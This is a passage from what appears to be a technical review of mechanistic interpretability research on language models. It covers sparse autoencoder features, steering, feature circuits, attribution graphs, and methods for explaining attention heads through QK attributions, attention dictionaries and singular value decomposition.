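Cunningham and colleagues tested how precisely dictionary features can isolate the information behind an answer. They used a variant of the John and Mary task, running Pythia-410M on "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" and on a second version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob". They then edited the residual stream of the first run at layer 11:

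$$x' = x + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar c_j - c_j)\, d_j$$

Here $c_j$ and $\bar c_j$ are the strengths of feature $j$ in the first and second runs, and $F$ is the set of patched features. If a "Bob" feature drops from 4 to 0 and a "Vanessa" feature rises from 0 to 4, the edit subtracts four units of the "Bob" direction, adds four units of the "Vanessa" direction, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

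The researchers used an automatic search on 50 examples to rank the features, then patched more and more of them in that order. They measured how close the edited model's predictions came to those for the second sentence. Reaching a given closeness took fewer patches and smaller changes with sparse features than with principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage.

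With the sparsest dictionaries, patching could not bring the predictions as close to the target, no matter how many features were patched. This follows from the formula, because patching every feature swaps one reconstruction for the other but leaves in $x'$ whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct in the first activation. The comparison also leaves out directions trained for the task, such as those from distributed alignment search, which might need even fewer patches. The SAE's advantage over these is that it was not trained for this task.

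### Removing and amplifying features

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, using a dictionary of 4,096 features. One feature was active on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens where the feature was active, and 98% of those where it was most strongly active. No neuron had a similar role, and the one whose activity matched the feature's most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

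To test the feature's effect, they subtracted its contribution from the MLP activation and ran the rest of the model. The model became worse at predicting Arabic characters, and the only tokens it predicted better were punctuation marks that other scripts also use. When they instead prompted the model with a list of numbers written in digits and held the feature at its maximum value, the model generated text that matched the feature's label.

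Templeton and colleagues did similar experiments on a much larger model. They held individual features at multiples of their highest observed value, a method called steering:

| Feature | Setting | Change in Claude 3 Sonnet's output |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 × maximum | describes itself as the bridge |
| errors in code | 3 × maximum | invents an error message for correct code |
| errors in code | −5 × maximum | gives the result that faulty code would have had without the fault |
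| addition | 5 × maximum | answers 3 for a function that multiplies 1 by 2 |

In the last case, Claude also explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. The code-error feature works in both directions, which is good evidence that later layers can use it as a sign of an error.

Steering shows what a feature can cause when it is unusually strong. Setting a feature to several times its normal maximum may produce internal states that never occur in ordinary use, so the results don't show how much the feature contributes to a normal answer. Researchers measure that contribution by removing the feature from a normal run.

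Templeton and colleagues did this for the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which Claude correctly completes with "Sacramento". They set each active feature to zero in turn and measured the change in the score for "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". The five features with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, all plausible steps towards the answer.

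The Lakers feature ranked only 70th by activity and the California feature 97th. Of the ten most active features, only three were among the ten with the largest effects. A list of the most active features would therefore explain the answer poorly, even if every label were correct. Attribution patching identified the features with the largest effects much better, with eight of its top ten also in the top ten by actual effect.

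When the question was about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers features still had the largest effects on the answer "Boston", but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. The effects therefore depend on the question as well as the subject. Templeton and colleagues describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked. When they applied the same analysis to some other prompts, they found only features close to the input or output, perhaps because the important steps happened before or after the one layer they studied.

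### Sparse feature circuits

To follow a computation through several layers, Marks, Rager and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M (*Sparse Feature Circuits*, 2024). They wrote each activation as a sum of features plus an error term for whatever the SAE missed. They then used a more accurate version of attribution patching to estimate how much each feature and error term affects the output. They kept those with large effects, which produced a circuit whose parts are features instead of heads and layers.

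Their main test was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". To check a circuit, they fixed everything outside it at its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(C)$ is the preference with only the circuit $C$ running normally, $m(M)$ is the preference of the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the preference with everything fixed at its average. If these are 3, 4 and 0, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75. The test starts at layer 2 because earlier layers mostly handle specific words, which differ between the examples used to find the circuit and those used to test it.

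Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it. This comparison favours the SAEs because each error term is an entire vector, which can carry far more information than a neuron. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream's error terms, performance dropped severely. But removing a few parts of the circuit eliminated the model's ability to do the task, even with all the error terms left in place, whereas hundreds of neurons had to be removed for the same effect.

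Marks and colleagues also examined a small circuit for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete", not "managers". Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, and others detect the clause that follows it. The circuit then carries the subject's number to the end of the clause, where further features promote a matching verb. This account is easy to follow, but the circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21. They had limited it to 86 parts so that they could label them all.

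### Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

Marks and colleagues then used a feature circuit to change how a classifier works. They trained the classifier on biographies to tell professors from nurses. All the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could learn to recognise gender instead of profession. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

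The circuit behind the classifier's predictions contained 67 features. Marks and colleagues read the texts that activated each one, looked at its effects on the output, and judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, such as features that promote words associated with women. They set these 55 to zero. The table shows accuracy on the balanced test set in percent, where 50% for gender means that the predictions no longer reveal it:

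| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Marks and colleagues retrained the classifier on the same biased biographies, so it could have relearned the gender cue if much of that cue had remained. It did not, and it was almost as accurate as a classifier trained on balanced data. Removing neurons worked less well, even though the researchers used the balanced data to choose them.

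However, the task may be too easy to show that SAEs are useful. A follow-up, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, reports that removing only ten features just after the model's input vectors gave 85.6% accuracy on profession and 72.3% on the worst group. These features mostly correspond to particular words. Without an SAE, deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased biographies before training a classifier on them gave 93.7% and 89.2%. The intervention on the features did what Marks and colleagues intended, but deleting a list of words would have worked as well here.

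In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tried to reduce stereotypes about professions in Google's Gemma-2-9B without making the model worse at recognising demographic groups. Removing features chosen by their estimated effect on the output reduced race and gender stereotypes while preserving the model's ability to recognise the groups from names. For stereotypes about education, removing features chosen by correlation worked better.

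### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE splits one activation into features, but it doesn't show how an MLP layer computes one set of features from another. A transcoder addresses this by replacing the layer's computation with a wide, sparse set of features that predicts the layer's output from its input.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a^{k}$ is the list of feature strengths at layer $k$, the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

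$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

where $W^{k\to\ell}$ holds the directions that layer-$k$ features write at layer $\ell$. A concept that several layers pass along can then be one feature, instead of a separate copy in each layer. As with an SAE, training combines the reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty.

To explain the answer to one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLP layers with the transcoder's features and add error terms that make up the difference from the original model. They also hold the attention weights and the rescaling steps at their values for this prompt. Everything between two features is then linear, so the input to each feature is a simple sum. The contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

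$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's strength and $w_{s\to t}$ combines all the linear routes from one to the other, through the residual stream and through what attention heads copy.

Suppose a "Texas" feature and a "capital" feature both feed into a feature that promotes the word "Austin". The "Texas" feature has a strength of 2 and a weight of 0.75, and the "capital" feature has a strength of 1 and a weight of 1. If an error term contributes −0.3, the "Austin" feature's total input is 1.5 + 1 − 0.3 = 2.2, and it becomes active if this exceeds its threshold. An attribution graph draws the features, input tokens, error terms and possible answers as nodes, and these contributions as the links between them.

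Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. Ameisen and colleagues remove those with little influence on the answer, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and causes a 20% drop in the share of behaviour explained. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this takes a lot of manual work. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds similar graphs for models that process both images and text, using a separate transcoder for each layer.

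### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. In one example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised that Dallas and Austin go together, or it could first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then find the capital of Texas.

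In the attribution graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital-promoting features together activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin".

Because the graph describes a replacement for the model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the model itself. They labelled and grouped the features before seeing the results of these tests, which made it harder to adjust the explanation afterwards. They then set one group at a time to a negative multiple of its normal strength:

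- Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group but hardly affected the features that promote capitals. The model then named the capitals of other states.
- Suppressing the "capital" group weakened the features that promote capitals but hardly affected the "Texas" group.
- Suppressing the features that promote capitals led the model to continue with something other than a capital.

They also replaced the intermediate step. They identified a group of California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, then suppressed the Texas group and activated the California group on the Dallas prompt. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas".

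The swap alone would be weaker evidence, because a strong enough California signal might have overridden some other route to the answer. But suppressing "Dallas" also weakened "Texas", which supports the idea that the model normally takes this step. Some of the agreement with the graph is automatic, because the method holds features up to a chosen layer at their altered values. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

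Another useful check is to perturb unrelated features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes such a control, which randomly selects the same number of features in each layer from outside the labelled groups. If perturbing these features had the same effect as perturbing a labelled group, the labels would not explain that effect.

### An attention map, a causal trace and a feature graph for the same prompt

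For the Dallas prompt, the three methods would give different kinds of answer:

| Method | What it would report | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Attention map | how much each head at "is" attends to "Dallas", "state", "capital" and the other tokens | what the head copies from "Dallas" and whether later layers use it |
| Causal trace, with noise added to "Dallas" | the layers and positions where restoring an activation brings back "Austin" | whether the restored activation represents Dallas, Texas, Austin or all of them |
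| Attribution graph | a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", and a more direct path | why the heads attended where they did, and what the error terms contain |

Attention visualisation and causal tracing could give the same results whether the model memorised the answer or worked it out in two steps. In both cases, a head might attend from "is" to "Dallas", and restoring the activation at "Dallas" might bring back the answer. The graph separates the two routes because it has a node for "Texas", which a researcher can suppress or replace.

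Causal tracing has the advantage of needing no trained dictionary. It restores the model's own activations, so its results don't depend on whether a transcoder has learned the right features. Distributed alignment search could also test for a "state" variable, but a researcher would have to propose that variable first.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, for a rhyming couplet. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had wrongly expected it to choose the rhyme only on reaching the last word, by combining features for the required sound with features for the meaning of the sentence.

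The attribution graph instead pointed to the line break before the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" were active there and activated features for two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit". These rhyme features then contributed to the choice of "rabbit" at the end of the line. The model had therefore represented candidate endings before it wrote the first word of the line.

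To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem. They made this change at one token at a time and measured the probability of a different final word. Only the change at the line break had an effect. If the features merely made the model more likely to say a word soon afterwards, a change nearer the end of the line should have worked at least as well.

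A causal trace could also have found that the line break matters, but it would not have identified "rabbit" and "habit" as the words the model was considering. The features led the researchers to an explanation they had not expected, which they could then test by intervening. This example is one of their successes, however, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

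### Reconstruction error

All these explanations leave out part of the model. Studies have measured the missing part in several ways:

- When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.
- In the one-layer model, the reconstruction of the MLP activations preserved 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP layer provides. A dictionary of 131,072 features preserved 94.5%.
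- The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which could leave as much as 35% unexplained.
- When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP layer of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder, its top prediction matched the original on 50% of prompts. They tested only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident, which excludes easy predictions.

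A small reconstruction error can still have a large effect on the model's output. Suppose an activation contains "in Seattle" with strength 3 and "not" with strength 0.5, in perpendicular directions, and the dictionary has no feature for "not". The squared error is 0.25 out of a total of 9.25, so the reconstruction accounts for 97% of the squared length. If the sentence is "The Space Needle is not in", the missing 3% could determine what the model outputs next.

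Adding an error term to the graph restores the missing part of the activation without explaining it. The term has outgoing links to later features but no incoming ones, so researchers cannot trace a path back beyond it. With the error terms included, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. Because this match is guaranteed, it is not evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way. To test that, researchers have to change a feature and check whether both models respond in the same way.

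Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but they take a lot of computing power to train and still miss features. Templeton and colleagues think their dictionaries may be orders of magnitude too small, and that finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet with their methods would take much more computing power than training the model did. About 65% of the features in their 34-million-feature dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which means much of the added capacity went unused.

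Missing features also make negative results hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhymes in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Claude may not have planned the rhyme, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

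## Explaining attention in terms of features

Attribution graphs are limited by their error terms and also by holding attention weights fixed. Because the weights are fixed, the graphs can show what a head copied from a position, but not why it attended there. Recent graphs, such as those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), still have this limitation.

Attribution graphs don't explain why attention heads attend where they do, and for some prompts that is the part that matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong direct link from features at the first "Sally" to the answer. This shows only that the model produced "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally", which an attention map could also have shown. In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues extended attribution graphs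 with two measurements that address this. Head loadings show which heads carried a link, and QK attributions show which features made those heads attend where they did.

### Head loadings and QK attributions

Suppose that a source feature $s$ at one position is linked to a target feature $t$ at a later position, one layer further on. Head $h$ contributes to this link by

$$L_h = a_s\, a_t\, \left(v_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s\right) A^h_{ts}$$

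Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the strengths of the source and target features, and $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their directions. The term in brackets measures how well the head's OV circuit turns the source direction into the target direction. $A^h_{ts}$ is the attention weight from the target's position to the source's.

If the strengths are 2 and 1, a head with a bracket of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.9 has a loading of 0.9, and a head with a bracket of 1 and a weight of 0.3 has a loading of 0.6. A third head that gives the source position all its attention but copies something unrelated would look the most important on an attention map, even though its bracket and loading are both 0.

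The formula works only for features in neighbouring layers. Between features further apart, information can pass through any head in each layer or stay in the residual stream. With 12 heads per layer, five layers allow 13⁵, or about 371,000, combinations. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each link crosses only one layer of heads. But links through MLP layers, which are linear with transcoders, become nonlinear and may hold only for the prompt under study.

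Kamath and colleagues then break down the attention score for each head with a high loading into contributions from pairs of query and key features, as described earlier, and rank the pairs by the size of their contributions.

### Why the model attends to "Sally"

Completing "Aunt" with "Sally" is an example of induction, in which the model predicts B after A because A was followed by B earlier in the text. A small set of heads carries the name from the first "Sally" to the second "Aunt". Their QK attributions show that they attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

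To test this, Kamath and colleagues took the heads with high loadings, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. They reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the input these heads use to decide where to attend. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The heads could still copy everything at "Sally" if they attended to it, so the effect must have come from the change in attention.

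It is somewhat surprising that the test needed so many heads. Kamath and colleagues suspect self-repair, in which a later head starts attending to "Sally" when an earlier one stops. In support of this, fewer than half as many heads were enough when the researchers froze the attention of all the others.

They also traced how "Sally" came to carry information about an aunt. Earlier heads attend from "Sally" to the word before it, mainly because a "first name" feature at "Sally" matches a "title before a name" feature at "Aunt". These heads copy to "Sally" the information that the previous token was "Aunt". However, the explanation leaves out word order. If a text mentioned several names with titles, "Sally" should attend to the nearest title, and the features in this analysis don't explain how the heads would choose it.

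A head can also attend to a token because of more than one pair of matching features. When the aunt is called "Mary Sue" and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". A "Mary" feature on the query side matches a "token after Mary" feature on the key side, and "name of an aunt or uncle" features on both sides match independently. The mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contribute little. No single pair of directions can produce this pattern. Kamath and colleagues found several other interactions in the same heads.

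Claude completes the French for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand", but inhibiting "opposite" features on the query side made it predict French synonyms of "small" instead. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) studies a similar prompt about the opposite of "large" in a model given extra training to make its attention sparse. In that model, a small set of heads routes the information, and their queries respond to features for large quantities, comparisons and contrast. The resulting explanation is shorter, but it applies to the retrained model.

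### Choosing an answer and checking a fact

On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses option B, 1945. The original attribution graph linked the letter "B" in the question directly to the answer, without showing why the model attended to that option.

Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads match a feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question with a "correct answer" feature at the option. The heads also generally tend to attend to correct answers, whatever features are active on the query side. The researchers tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features at option B and adding them at option A or C, and report that the results support the mechanism. But they could not fully explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct. In the graph, features for 1945 and the end of the war appeared to contribute, but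 error terms hid the inputs from other tokens.

The second case is a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. Claude answers "Yes", and it answers "No" if "red" replaces "yellow". In both versions, the features behind the answer receive strong input from "banana", mostly from rather general features for nouns. These inputs gave no clear reason for the different answers. The difference was in the heads that carried them, which Kamath and colleagues call concordance and discordance heads:

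| Feature pair | Concordance heads | Discordance heads |
|---|---|---|
| yellow and banana | attend more | attend less |
| red and banana | attend less | attend more |

When attending to "banana", the concordance heads output a signal that the property is plausible, while the discordance heads output a signal that the statement doesn't fit. An ordinary attribution graph hides this mechanism because it adds up the contributions of all heads.

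To test this explanation, Kamath and colleagues strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" feature in the queries of the concordance and discordance heads, while the prompt still said "yellow". Attention to "banana" fell in the concordance heads and rose in the discordance heads, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head could also reverse the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" took larger changes than the reverse, perhaps because several concordance heads check different aspects of a statement and "Yes" requires a match on all of them.

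The same heads seem to check arithmetic. When the model is asked whether 18+5=23, they compare a feature for numbers that are 5 apart with the number 5. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the right answer first and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this in either case.

### One head with three functions

Labels such as "concordance head" come from a few prompts, and the same head may do something else in other texts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for checking this, which shows a head's attention across many texts together with the features behind its QK and OV circuits.

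One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku was known from earlier work for helping to measure the width of a line of text. Luger and colleagues found that it has three functions:

- It attends from a line break to a previous line break, which is how it measures line width.
- It connects parts of long words that the model splits into tokens, such as "interpret" and "ability".
- It connects the parts of a year, attending from "776" to "1" in 1776.

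The head's queries, keys and outputs for these three functions form separate clusters along their main directions of variation. This makes it less likely that the three are a single function. The functions also cover most of the examples that Luger and colleagues looked at.

For the years, QK attributions pair a feature for the token "1" with a feature for the three digits that follow. This suggests the head works for any year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention maps nor the QK attributions had shown this limit. A list of feature pairs can therefore explain why a head attended to a token in one text without predicting what it will do in another.

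The head that selects multiple-choice answers also picks out relevant content in dialogues and in sentiment classification, and none of the texts on which it was most active was a multiple-choice question. Different features are active in each task. They are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them to similar vectors. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has a single general function, but say they can't describe it precisely enough to test.

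### Attending to "a" because of Zambia

Features help most in explaining attention when the attended token seems to have nothing to do with the text. For example, in a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attends from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The pair of features that contributes most to this attention score is an Ivory Coast feature on the query side and a Zambia feature on the key side.

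Luger and colleagues already suspected that this head detects places that don't belong together. They had written 185 sentences, each listing five cities as being in the same country although one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If the head's attention did not depend on geography, this would happen about 20% of the time.

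The head does this through its query and key weights. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.17. After these weights transform the vectors and the averages are subtracted, the similarity is −0.47, compared with 0.01 for cities in other countries. The head therefore assigns low attention scores from a country to its own cities.

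In the text about Zambia, Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it was 0.10. The median for the other 51 African countries was only 0.27, so the match with Zambia accounts for only part of the drop. Comparing 0.08 with 0.27 is therefore a better way to measure the match's effect.

The Zambia features reach "a" through another head in an earlier layer. That head attends from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity, Chikumbuso, which appears earlier in the text, and writes the Zambia features that the later head reads. An attention map for the later head alone would show a large weight on "a" but nothing about Zambia.

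Luger and colleagues don't claim to have explained this head completely. It is active on some texts that have nothing to do with places, and on others that mention only places from the same region.

### Learning features for attention layers

If one head performs several functions, and several heads jointly perform another, individual heads may be the wrong units of analysis. Researchers have therefore trained sparse dictionaries for attention layers, as they have for the residual stream and MLP layers.

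The simplest approach is to train a sparse autoencoder on an attention layer's output. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues did this for models with up to 2 billion parameters in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They found features for induction and for short- and long-range context. They also used the features to study every head in GPT-2 small, and estimated that at least 90% have several unrelated functions. These autoencoders describe what the heads output but not why they attended where they did. The same feature can also get its input from different heads on different prompts.

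Multi-token transcoders, which Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, introduced in 2025, include the movement between tokens. Each feature works in three steps:

1. An encoder measures the feature at every source position.
2. The feature moves to other positions according to a learned mixture of the original heads' attention maps.
3. A decoder writes the feature's direction at the destination.

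For example, suppose one head gives half its attention to "le" and half to "is", while another gives half to "le" and half to "city". A feature that combines the two heads equally gives "le" a weight of 0.5 and the other two tokens 0.25 each, so it picks out "le" more selectively than either head does. A feature can also give a head negative weight, which subtracts that head's attention from another's.

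Jermyn and colleagues trained such transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attended to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. However, the transcoder reuses the original attention maps, so it can't be used to explain how the model produced them.

Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) learns new attention maps instead. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces each attention layer with thousands of small heads that can each write in only one direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 small heads replace the 32 original ones in a layer, and only 128 are active at each token.

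With the prompt "36+62=", three of the small heads fetch information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. An attention map from "=" to "36" could not show that the first number reaches the end of the prompt as three overlapping facts.

He and colleagues scored Lorsa heads and sparse autoencoder features on how well automatic descriptions fit them. In 24 layer-by-layer comparisons on Pythia-160M, the Lorsa heads scored better in 6, worse in 3 and about the same in 15. But most Lorsa heads were never active, and groups of them share the same query and key weights, so it is unclear whether one can understand each head on its own.

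The three methods differ mainly in how they treat attention maps:

| Method | What it learns | Source of the attention maps |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output autoencoder | directions in the layer's output | the original heads |
| Multi-token transcoder | features that move between tokens | a learned mixture of the original heads |
| Lorsa | thousands of small heads | newly learned query and key weights |

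Researchers can now combine Lorsa with transcoders to build attribution graphs. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* uses a method from Fudan University to offer such graphs for the small model Qwen3-1.7B. For each Lorsa head in the graph, it lists the query and key features that contribute most to that head's attention. In principle, this closes the gap left by frozen attention, but the explanation now depends on two trained replacements instead of one.

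### Does one feature spread over several heads?

Dictionaries for attention would be especially useful if models store attention features in superposition, with one feature spread over several heads. Anthropic researchers have reached different conclusions about the evidence for this.

In 2025, Jermyn and colleagues reported "significant evidence" of attention superposition. They trained a version of the multi-token transcoder in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error as the unrestricted one, and its features more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated. They also found signs that features extend across layers. An autoencoder trained on the value vectors of two layers together needed roughly half as many active features as two separate autoencoders.

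In 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspect attention superposition occurs but know of no confirmed example in a real language model. They would count a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear across several heads together, so a group of heads that are each interpretable on their own would not qualify.

The two statements are compatible because the 2025 evidence is indirect. Features limited to one head would also perform worse if several heads did the same job, each in an understandable way. He and colleagues report that about 25% of their Lorsa heads are spread over several original heads. One of these, which predicts a repeated "you", draws almost equally on two original heads that each perform induction on their own. This looks more like duplicated work than a feature hidden across heads.

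A head can have several functions without superposition. It can write the output of each function in a different direction, which later layers can read separately. A neuron in an MLP layer writes in only one direction, so if it has several meanings, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether their head with three functions involves superposition.

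### Finding directions in the head's own weights

Some methods explain attention without training a dictionary. They start from the matrix that combines a head's query and key weights, $\Omega = W_Q^\top W_K$, and use singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of simple parts:

$$\Omega = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad x_i^\top \Omega\, x_j = \sum_k (x_i \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

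Each part is a channel that matches one direction $u_k$ on the query side with one direction $v_k$ on the key side, with strength $\sigma_k$.

The name-end head from the earlier mathematical example shows how this works. The rows of its table of feature pairs are "expects a place" and "preposition", and the columns are "landmark" and "end of a name":

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = 2.83 \begin{pmatrix} 0.71 \\ 0.71 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 1.41 \begin{pmatrix} -0.71 \\ 0.71 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

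With all four features present at strength 1, the first channel contributes 1.41 × 2.83 × 1 = 4 and the second contributes 0. The whole score therefore comes from "end of a name" on the key side, which agrees with the earlier result. A channel's direction is not necessarily a single feature. On the query side, the first channel's direction is an equal mixture of two features because the head responds to both in the same way.

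*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) gives indirect evidence that the directions often correspond to features in trained models. If they do, a few channels should explain most of a head's attention to a token. In the language-model heads the paper examines, attention does become concentrated in a few channels during training.

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, use the channels to trace where a head's attention to a token comes from. They look for the smallest sets of earlier components and of channels without which the head would not have attended to that token. To simplify the search, they replace the softmax with a linear measure, the token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. They also find signals that direct heads to attention sinks.

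Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) improved the method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* by calculating the effect on the real attention weights. Their version considers each earlier component's contribution to each channel separately, and removes the most important contributions one by one until the attention weight falls below a threshold. On the John and Mary task in Gemma-2 2B, this reduced the average circuit from 7,086 links to 215.

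An analysis of GPT-2 small shows that head 9 in layer 9, a name mover, uses different information to attend to the right name depending on whether that name comes first or second in the sentence. If it comes second, as "Kelly" does in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the head responds mainly to a signal for the second item in a pair. If it comes first, the head uses more general signals about sentence structure. Patching the whole head would show that it matters in both cases, but not that it uses different signals in each.

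Franco and colleagues also traced Gemma-2 2B's answer to the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. An MLP layer adds a signal at "is" that makes an attention head look for geographic associations. The head then attends to "Dallas" and moves information about "Austin" to the end of the prompt. This answers the question that the attribution graph for Claude left open, but for a different model. However, the method can't explain how the MLP layer produced the signal.

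The labels for the signals are also uncertain. Franco and colleagues used a language model to write and judge them. They counted a signal as interpretable if its description fitted the texts where the signal was strongest significantly better than it fitted random texts. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models. The test is lenient because a vague description can pass it.

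Methods that analyse a model only at the level of components can't make such distinctions. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, also trace attention scores backwards through a model, but they divide the scores among heads, MLP layers and input tokens, not features.

### Testing a proposed reason for attention

Researchers who already have a feature in mind can look for it directly. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, compare queries $q$ with two groups of keys $k$, one that matches the query in the chosen feature and one that doesn't:

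$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q k^\top \mid \text{match}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}\right]$$

If the two groups are otherwise alike, everything except the chosen feature cancels. Singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ then gives the directions that represent the feature in the queries and the keys.

Lee and colleagues studied heads in Llama-3.1-8B that pick out items of a requested category, such as fruits, from a list. Each of the five categories needed only one direction. Swapping the values of a fruit and an animal along these five directions moved attention from the fruit to the animal, but some attention stayed on the fruit. The heads must therefore also use features outside these directions.

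The model was then given a list of nine objects and their boxes and asked which box contains the jam. Some attention heads used two features, the object's place in the list (represented in 2 or 3 dimensions) and the identity of the word (9 or 10 dimensions). Swapping either feature moved some of the attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it. Changing random directions had almost no effect. Even here, the two features left part of the attention scores unexplained.

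The researcher has to propose the feature first, as with distributed alignment search. Lee and colleagues also tested the method on small trained heads with known features. When the features together needed more dimensions than the head had, the head stored them in superposition, and the method no longer recovered their true dimensions.

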